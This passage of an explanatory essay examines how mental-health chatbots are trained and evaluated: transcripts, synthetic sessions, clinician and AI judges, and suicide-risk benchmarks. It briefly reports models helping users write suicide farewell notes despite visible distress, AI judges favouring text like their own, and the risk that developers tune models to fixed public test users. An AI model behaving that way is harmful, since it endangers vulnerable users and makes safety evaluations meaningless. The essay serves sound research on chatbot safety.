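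Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on MentalChat16K's paraphrased coaching sessions. Llama 2's average score rose from 4.02 to 7.66. Most of that gain probably has little to do with counselling, because this version had been trained only to continue text, and almost any question-and-answer data would have taught it to reply properly.

Mistral-Instruct had already been trained to answer questions, so it is a better test. Its average score fell slightly after training on these sessions, from 7.99 to 7.76, but the two AI judges disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo scored the fine-tuned model lower on all seven qualities, while Gemini Pro scored it higher on all seven. Human raters agreed with Gemini Pro. They ranked seven models' replies from best to worst, and Mistral-Instruct's average rank improved from 3.20 to 2.55 after fine-tuning. But the raters were a postdoctoral researcher and three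 master's students with backgrounds in computing and medicine, so it is unknown which replies therapists would have preferred.

Another problem is that Xu and colleagues had used Mistral-Instruct itself to paraphrase the transcripts, so the fine-tuned model was learning to imitate its own paraphrases of the coaches. This could have taught it what coaches talk about, but little about how they phrase it.

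### What could transcripts teach a fluent chatbot?

General chatbots already sound warm and write well, so transcripts are most useful if therapists do something that chatbots don't. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) looked for such differences. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to two scripted clients, one with a relationship problem and one who was depressed and became suicidal. Chatbots, including ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, answered the same messages.

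| Average per participant | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the client to say more | 6.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 times | 7.4 times |
| Offered reassurance | 0.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Affirmed something about the client | 0.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists asked questions roughly twice as often, made fewer than half as many suggestions, and used about a quarter as many words. They were typing, so their brevity can't be an effect of spoken conversation. Fine-tuning on message logs from therapists like these would probably lead a chatbot to ask more questions and give less advice.

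However, the chatbots date from May 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions. The client's messages were also scripted, so asking a question could not change what the client said next. The study therefore shows how therapists and chatbots behave, but not whose approach works better with a client.

Chatbot users may also have less patience for questions than therapy clients do. Jacobson told Depresh Mode that a psychologist might interview someone for three to six hours before starting treatment, but that people found it "completely unacceptable" when Therabot asked a lot of questions before offering any help. His team made it respond to the immediate problem early on. A model that closely copied human therapists' first sessions might lose users before the second session.

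Chatbots affirm clients more often than Scholich's therapists did, but that isn't necessarily a fault. *Beyond Reflection* (2026) labelled more than 300,000 counsellor utterances in KokoroChat and identified affirmation as a promising marker of quality, as scored by the counsellors who played the clients. Good sessions may just give counsellors more to affirm, but developers still shouldn't assume that a chatbot would improve by affirming as rarely as those therapists did.

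A general model may not need much counselling-specific training to write good individual replies. In *Can Large Language Models be Used to Provide Psychological Counselling?*, Inaba, Ukiyo and Takamizo (2024) asked outside counsellors to rate replies at selected moments in role-played sessions. They rated both the human counsellor's reply and one from GPT-4, which had no counselling training. GPT-4's replies were competitive with the humans'. If a 2023 model could match counsellors this closely without fine-tuning, the value of fine-tuning will have to be demonstrated over whole conversations.

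### Who judges the replies, and on what?

Most of these studies use a language model as judge, which is cheap but can penalise what models learn from human sessions. Qi showed this by scoring the same replies with a published rubric for counselling quality, which covers comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. The highest possible average is 2.25. GPT-5.4's long Chinese replies scored 2.23, and the human counsellors' replies scored 0.46. GPT-5.4's score fell to 0.41 when Qi instructed it to be brief.

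A developer who relied on this rubric would conclude that the counsellors were terrible and that training on their replies had damaged the model. The harm could be greater in preference training, where the same kind of judge supplies the reward and would push the chatbot back towards long answers. Judges may also favour writing that resembles their own. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo did this, as it consistently preferred models trained on text from its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

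Testing one reply at a time has a similar bias. A chatbot that gets only one turn has reason to fit sympathy, explanation and five suggestions into it. The benefit of a therapist's short question appears two or three turns later, after the client has answered. Single replies also can't reveal the habit that ruined Therabot's second model, because replying "go on" is harmless until the model does it so often that the replies become useless.

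Newer work tests whole conversations, but usually without people. *CounselTraj* (November 2026) has its counselling models talk to simulated clients, and a language model scores the dialogues. This can catch repetition and poor pacing, but simulated clients are too easy to help, which would hide the value of questioning clients patiently.

Studies that follow real users don't isolate the effect of the training data. Malgaroli (2025) tracked the symptoms of 305 adults for up to ten weeks while they used a chatbot designed for mental health. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery or show which training data helped.

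Another weakness is the size of the models. ChatCounselor, most of the MentalChat16K models and Qi's fine-tuned models have seven or eight billion parameters, so they are cheap to train but much less capable than the chatbots most people use. GPT-5.4 is the only recent leading model in any of these comparisons, and Qi tested it with instructions alone, without fine-tuning. No published study seems to have fine-tuned a leading model on human sessions and compared it with the same model given good instructions. A company with message logs could run that comparison, have therapists judge whole conversations without knowing which version was used, and then randomly assign clients to one version or the other.

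## What can be used instead of raw transcripts?

Most developers don't have the message logs to run that comparison. They can have a language model write the sessions, pay clinicians to write or act them, or stop imitating therapists and train on clinicians' judgements of the chatbot's own replies. Companies that have real sessions also have better options than fine-tuning on all of them equally.

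| Substitute | Whose consent it needs | Privacy risk | Main cost | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue written by a language model | Nobody's, unless real records seed it | Low | Computing time | Therapists like some of it, but no test against verbatim sessions |
| Dialogue written or acted by clinicians | The clinicians' | Very low | Thousands of paid hours | One trial of a chatbot, against a waiting list |
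| Clinicians' rankings and rubrics | The clinicians' | Very low with simulated users | Clinicians' time | Trained clinicians agree fairly well; no link to recovery yet |
| Real sessions weighted by outcome | Clients' and therapists' | Same as other training on sessions | Regular questionnaires | Untested for counselling |
| Real sessions under controlled access | Clients' and therapists' | Lower, but the finished model may leak | Secure computers and staff | Depends on the sessions |
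| Real sessions for testing only | Clients' and therapists', but fewer of them | Low if the text stays put | Clinicians' time | Good for checking other methods |

### Sessions written by language models

CACTUS, a 2024 collection of 31,577 sessions, uses the simplest method. GPT-4o gets a client profile, built from negative thoughts that crowdworkers wrote, and a plan for treating that client with CBT. It then writes both speakers' lines in one pass, so the model writing the client's lines already has the therapist's plan.

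*MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) splits the therapist's job among several models. One draws up a CBT plan from the client's intake form and first message. At each turn, five others each draft a reply using a different technique: reflecting, questioning, suggesting a solution, normalising the client's reaction, or explaining the problem. Another model selects the techniques that suit that turn, and a last one merges the corresponding drafts. A separate model plays a client with a positive, neutral or negative attitude. If a client says she hasn't slept since her father died, the reply might combine the reflecting draft ("You've been carrying this through every night") with the questioning one ("What goes through your mind when you lie down?").

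The other two methods start from real people's data. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used questionnaire scores and background details from 2,090 participants in a German study, with and without depression. Their method, SQPsych, turns each person's data into a plain-English description and gives it to two models, which play therapist and client. The data's terms of access ruled out sending any of it to OpenAI, so the team ran open models on its own machines, which took about three minutes a session. Because both models get the description, the one playing the therapist starts with much of the information a real therapist would have to ask for.

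For *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) used 76 real sessions with six clients of a university clinic, who had consented to research. Each session became a graph of how psychological processes affect one another. For example, fear of judgement might lead to overthinking, and mindfulness might reduce it. A locally run model also listed the strategies the therapist had used. GPT-4o then invented clients to fit each graph and wrote 760 sessions for them. In one case, it turned trouble adapting to new roles into a chef's struggle in a new restaurant and a widowed father's struggle to balance work and family.

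This requires much less of clients than training on transcripts does. A clinic can explain a project properly to six people, and the graph leaves out most of what would identify them. But six people from one clinic can't represent everyone who goes to therapy, and the team warns that models may overfit to so few patterns.

### How synthetic sessions compare with real ones

Of these teams, only Vu and colleagues compared their data with Psych8k, the collection of real sessions that GPT-4 reworded. They fine-tuned the same small Llama model on each dataset and had psychotherapists compare the models' replies to 120 difficult prompts without knowing which model wrote which. The therapists preferred the SQPsych model to the Psych8k model, though they often called the comparison a tie. They also preferred the SQPsych model to the model trained on CACTUS and to the original Llama.

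The original Llama did better than both fine-tuned models on a multiple-choice test based on counsellors' licensing exams. Its F1 score was 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the SQPsych model that the therapists had preferred and 0.45 for the Psych8k model. So fine-tuning on either collection seems to have removed some of the model's knowledge while making it sound more like a therapist.

I wouldn't conclude that synthetic sessions are better than real ones. GPT-4 wrote much of the wording in Psych8k, so the therapists were comparing two kinds of model-written text, one reply at a time. A fair test would include a model fine-tuned on verbatim message logs.

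The label "Psych8k" in *MAGneT* is easy to misread, because it refers to sessions that Mandal and colleagues generated themselves with the Psych8k project's prompt, without using any real sessions. Seven clinical psychologists compared 50 pairs of sessions and preferred MAGneT's to these 77.2% of the time, averaged over nine qualities. The "Psych8k" model in the fine-tuning comparison was trained on the same generated text.

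MAGneT did much worse against stronger collections. For *Graph2Counsel*, four licensed clinicians ranked sessions from four collections, matched by the client's problem. The average ranks are below, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| Collection | Main writing model | Competence | Authenticity | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Counsel | GPT-4o | 1.67 | 1.43 | 0.5% |
| SQPsych | Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 1.97 | 2.37 | 1.0% |
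| CACTUS | GPT-4o | 2.39 | 2.22 | 3.0% |
| MAGneT | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 3.98 | 3.99 | 1.0% |

The clinicians agreed well (0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the methods in the table used different writing models, so the results reflect the models as much as the methods. MAGneT came last and used by far the smallest model. In its own team's tests, a single 70-billion-parameter Llama given one prompt beat MAGneT's group of small models. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on a better writing model before splitting the work among several models.

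### When models copy one another's idea of therapy

Synthetic therapy conversations have recognisable patterns. In one Chinese collection that *CounselTraj* examines, 67.4% of the counsellor's lines end in a question mark, because the counsellor repeatedly offers sympathy and then asks a question. The clients explain nearly everything at the start, seldom give short answers and often report feeling better. Sessions in four synthetic collections are also short, averaging about 6 to 18 exchanges, compared with about 36 in KokoroChat, where trained counsellors play both parts.

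A model fine-tuned on such sessions learns these habits, and a similar model used as a judge may score them highly. GPT-4o wrote the *Graph2Counsel* sessions and, in one benchmark, also judged the model trained on them. Vu and colleagues' panel of AI judges gave synthetic therapists nearly full marks, while human experts were more reserved. Psychologists strongly preferred MAGneT's sessions with clients who had a negative attitude, but GPT-4o scored MAGneT slightly worse than its rival on those clients' emotions, possibly because it treated their distress as a sign of bad therapy.

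Developers have begun to correct how simulated clients behave. *ODRA* (Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated client a resistance level between 0 and 1. An unhelpful reply can raise the level by up to 0.15, and a helpful one can lower it by up to 0.10. At every turn, the level also moves 15% of the way back to that client's usual level. The level determines how guarded or dismissive the client's next message is. Licensed psychologists preferred the resulting sessions to those from earlier methods on 12 of 13 measures.

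*CounselTraj* bases the pacing of synthetic dialogues on human conversations. A model learns from KokoroChat the order in which counsellors and clients question, disclose, hesitate and summarise, then plans a similar sequence for a short synthetic dialogue. Another model then expands the dialogue. Three psychology students preferred the expanded versions more than 70% of the time. But when they compared the expanded versions with counselling dialogues from professional books, they preferred the book dialogues 46% of the time and the expanded versions 28% of the time, with the rest tied.

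*Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses another gap, the missing history between sessions. The team used published case reports to generate about six linked sessions for each of 1,400 clients, and trained a model to keep notes from one session to the next. Some reports contained fragments of real dialogue, which the team included in its prompts as examples.

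PsyDial, a Chinese collection, keeps the counsellor's lines from real sessions and uses a language model to rewrite the client's. The resulting dialogues suit fine-tuning, but the counsellor's lines can still reveal who the client is, and the clients in the rewritten dialogues again disclose most at the start of the session.

### Dialogue written or acted by clinicians

Clinicians can write both sides of a conversation, which lets them choose what the model should learn. They can include a client who mentions suicide only in passing, write for a chat window, and leave out the murmurs a therapist makes in person. This exposes nobody's session, provided the writers don't base their invented clients too closely on real ones.

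Therabot's team spent more than 100,000 hours on its dialogues and related work. Role-play takes less work per conversation but is still slow. KokoroChat's 6,589 sessions each took two counsellors about an hour, or more than 13,000 counsellor hours in total, before anyone checked the text. A company would struggle to repeat that in every language and for every school of therapy.

Acted clients seem to reveal themselves more naturally than synthetic ones. In KokoroChat, clients' messages start short, grow longer as they open up, and shorten again towards the end. *CounselTraj* finds a similar pattern in AnnoMI, the collection of demonstration videos. Both datasets are acted, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely their clients resemble real ones. A counsellor playing a client knows what a good session looks like and may help the session go well, and neither person is in danger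 if a reply goes wrong.

For these reasons, I'd use written dialogue for rare or dangerous situations, where a developer wants one considered answer, and role-play to teach pacing. Synthetic dialogue can then add variety at little cost, with clinicians reading a sample of it.

### Clinicians as judges

A clinician can rank two replies much faster than she can write a session, and the model doesn't have to copy anyone's style. But OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time, so a single clinician's ranking is a rather noisy training signal.

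A rubric can reduce the noise by breaking a judgement into smaller questions. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test, developed at the US mental health company Spring Health, of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. A language model plays 100 invented users, ten of whom aren't at risk, in two conversations each. A second model then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicidal thoughts. The answers produce ratings in five areas: noticing possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human help, being supportive, and staying within the limits of an AI. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

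*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version with the ratings of six experienced clinicians. Each of 90 simulated conversations was rated by three of the six. Agreement was 0.77 between clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' consensus. These figures are corrected for chance agreement, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Without the correction, agreement between pairs of clinicians was about 83%.

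That is good agreement for this field, but all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric together, so outsiders might agree less. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because a conversation with no sign of risk counts as "not relevant" in all five areas. The clinicians differed on how realistic the simulated users were.

The largest recent set of results comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published tests of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly when a user asked for creative writing or role-play about suicide. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes even when the user's distress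 was apparent. In September, Spring Health (2026) opened a second VERA-MH rubric, on harm from other people, for public comment.

Developers could use such a rubric as the reward in preference training. The model would learn to meet the rubric's criteria, which is useful only as far as those criteria are right. Belli and colleagues warn that their invented users are public and fixed, so a developer could tune a model to them. VERA-MH also measures only safety, so a chatbot could get top marks in all five areas without helping anyone's depression.

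### Imitation against preference on the same 50 sessions

In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation. Tahir used the language model Mistral-Large to write 100 sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy and kept the best 50. He then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on them, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with ORPO, a preference optimisation method that uses pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse.

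Each version then treated the same 150 simulated patients. Fidelity to the therapy averaged 29.5 points after ORPO, 26.3 for the untrained model and 22.1 after fine-tuning. Empathy scores followed the same order. Having the model write out its reasoning before each reply raised the fine-tuned version's fidelity score to 24.8, still below the untrained model's, and made no difference to the ORPO version.

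Tahir attributes the result to ORPO teaching the process of therapy while fine-tuning teaches its content. A simpler explanation may be that fifty sessions are very few, and a small model that imitates them closely can pick up their phrases and lose some of its general ability. The judge was also a version of Mistral-Large, the model that wrote the training sessions, though Tahir had fine-tuned the judge on human ratings. The result is a good reason to try preference training when examples are scarce, but we can learn little from it about fine-tuning a large model on thousands of real sessions.

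### Giving better sessions more weight

A company with outcome scores doesn't have to choose between keeping a session and discarding it. It can multiply each session's part of the training loss by a weight:

L = − Σ wᵢ · log p(therapist turnsᵢ | conversation so far), where wᵢ ∝ exp(Aᵢ/β)

A, the advantage, is how much more the client improved than the company would have predicted from her starting score and circumstances. β controls how strongly the weights favour good outcomes.

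Suppose three clients have logs of equal length, and the company expected each to improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9. They improve by 10, 6 and 2 points, so their advantages are 4, 0 and −4. The table shows each client's share of the total weight.

| Advantage | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 40.2% |
| 0 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 32.9% |
| −4 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 26.9% |

The exponential weight comes from maximising expected advantage minus a penalty, which is β times the model's distance from the recorded therapists. The best possible model under this objective gives each reply its original probability multiplied by exp(A/β) and rescaled, where A is the reply's advantage. A large β keeps the model close to ordinary fine-tuning, while a small one makes it follow the few most successful cases. Because the weight is always positive, the model still imitates the worst sessions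 a little. Teaching it to avoid them would take preference training.

Luck can distort this method, as it can when a company keeps only the clients who improved most. With β at 4 and outcomes as spread out as in Saxon and colleagues' English data, 1,000 weighted clients would provide only about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones.

Weighting the data by therapist works better than dropping the bottom fifth of therapists. The company would base the weights on each therapist's average advantage, shrunk towards zero to allow for small caseloads. On the same English figures, with 30 clients per therapist and β at 2, the weighted therapists would be about 0.7 points better than average, compared with about 0.4 from dropping the bottom fifth. The effective size of the data would still be about 71% of the original.

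All this requires a questionnaire at the start and end of treatment, a record of which therapist saw whom, and enough background to predict each client's improvement. Scores from every session would help show when a client began to improve. The developer doesn't need to see any of this data, because the company can calculate the weights, attach a rounded weight to each transcript, and then remove the IDs. No one seems to have tested such weights on a counselling model yet.

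### Controlled access for developers

A company or clinic can also let a developer train on sessions without handing them over. In a secure research environment, like those planned under Europe's health data rules, the developer sends its code to computers that the data holder controls. Staff approve the project, log what happens, and check everything before it leaves. Vu and colleagues used the German questionnaires under similar terms, then released their synthetic sessions and trained models.

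A trained model can reproduce parts of the sessions in its training data, so the data holder should add canaries (unique, made-up passages) to the data before training and try to extract them afterwards. If the model reproduces them, the data holder can refuse to release it, or keep it on its own systems and let users reach it only through a chat window.

A data trust is an independent body that holds transcripts on clients' behalf and decides who may use them, on terms the clients have agreed to. A client could, for example, allow research but not commercial chatbots. The trust could also keep a record of which transcript belongs to which client, without sharing it with developers, so that clients could still withdraw their transcripts before the next round of training.

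Large AI companies guard their models' weights closely and would probably refuse to copy them onto a trust's computers. The trust would also need expensive processors and people who know how to test models. This arrangement therefore suits small open models better than the general chatbots most people use, unless a large company agrees to train inside an environment that outsiders control.

### Sessions as a test

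Transcripts can be used to test a model rather than train it, which takes far fewer sessions and leaves nothing in the model's weights. A clinic could ask a few hundred clients for permission, stop each transcript at a chosen point, and have a model write the next reply. Therapists would compare that reply with the original therapist's without knowing which was which. The clinic should include points where the therapist's reply went badly, or the test will only measure how closely the model resembles a therapist. The clinic also needs a contract that stops the model's provider from storing the text, and must keep the transcripts unpublished so that later models don't train on them.

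Therapy sessions are an imperfect test of a chatbot, however. Belli and colleagues point out that people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist, so a model could do well on session transcripts and still mishandle a blunt message.

Records of real chatbot use are closer to the conversations a supportive AI will have, and developers can learn from them without the conversations being shared. For Transluce's tests, AI companies scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce only anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. A therapy company could similarly use its message logs to report how many messages clients typically send before they mention suicide, or how often they reject a suggestion. Developers could use those figures to make simulated clients harder to help.
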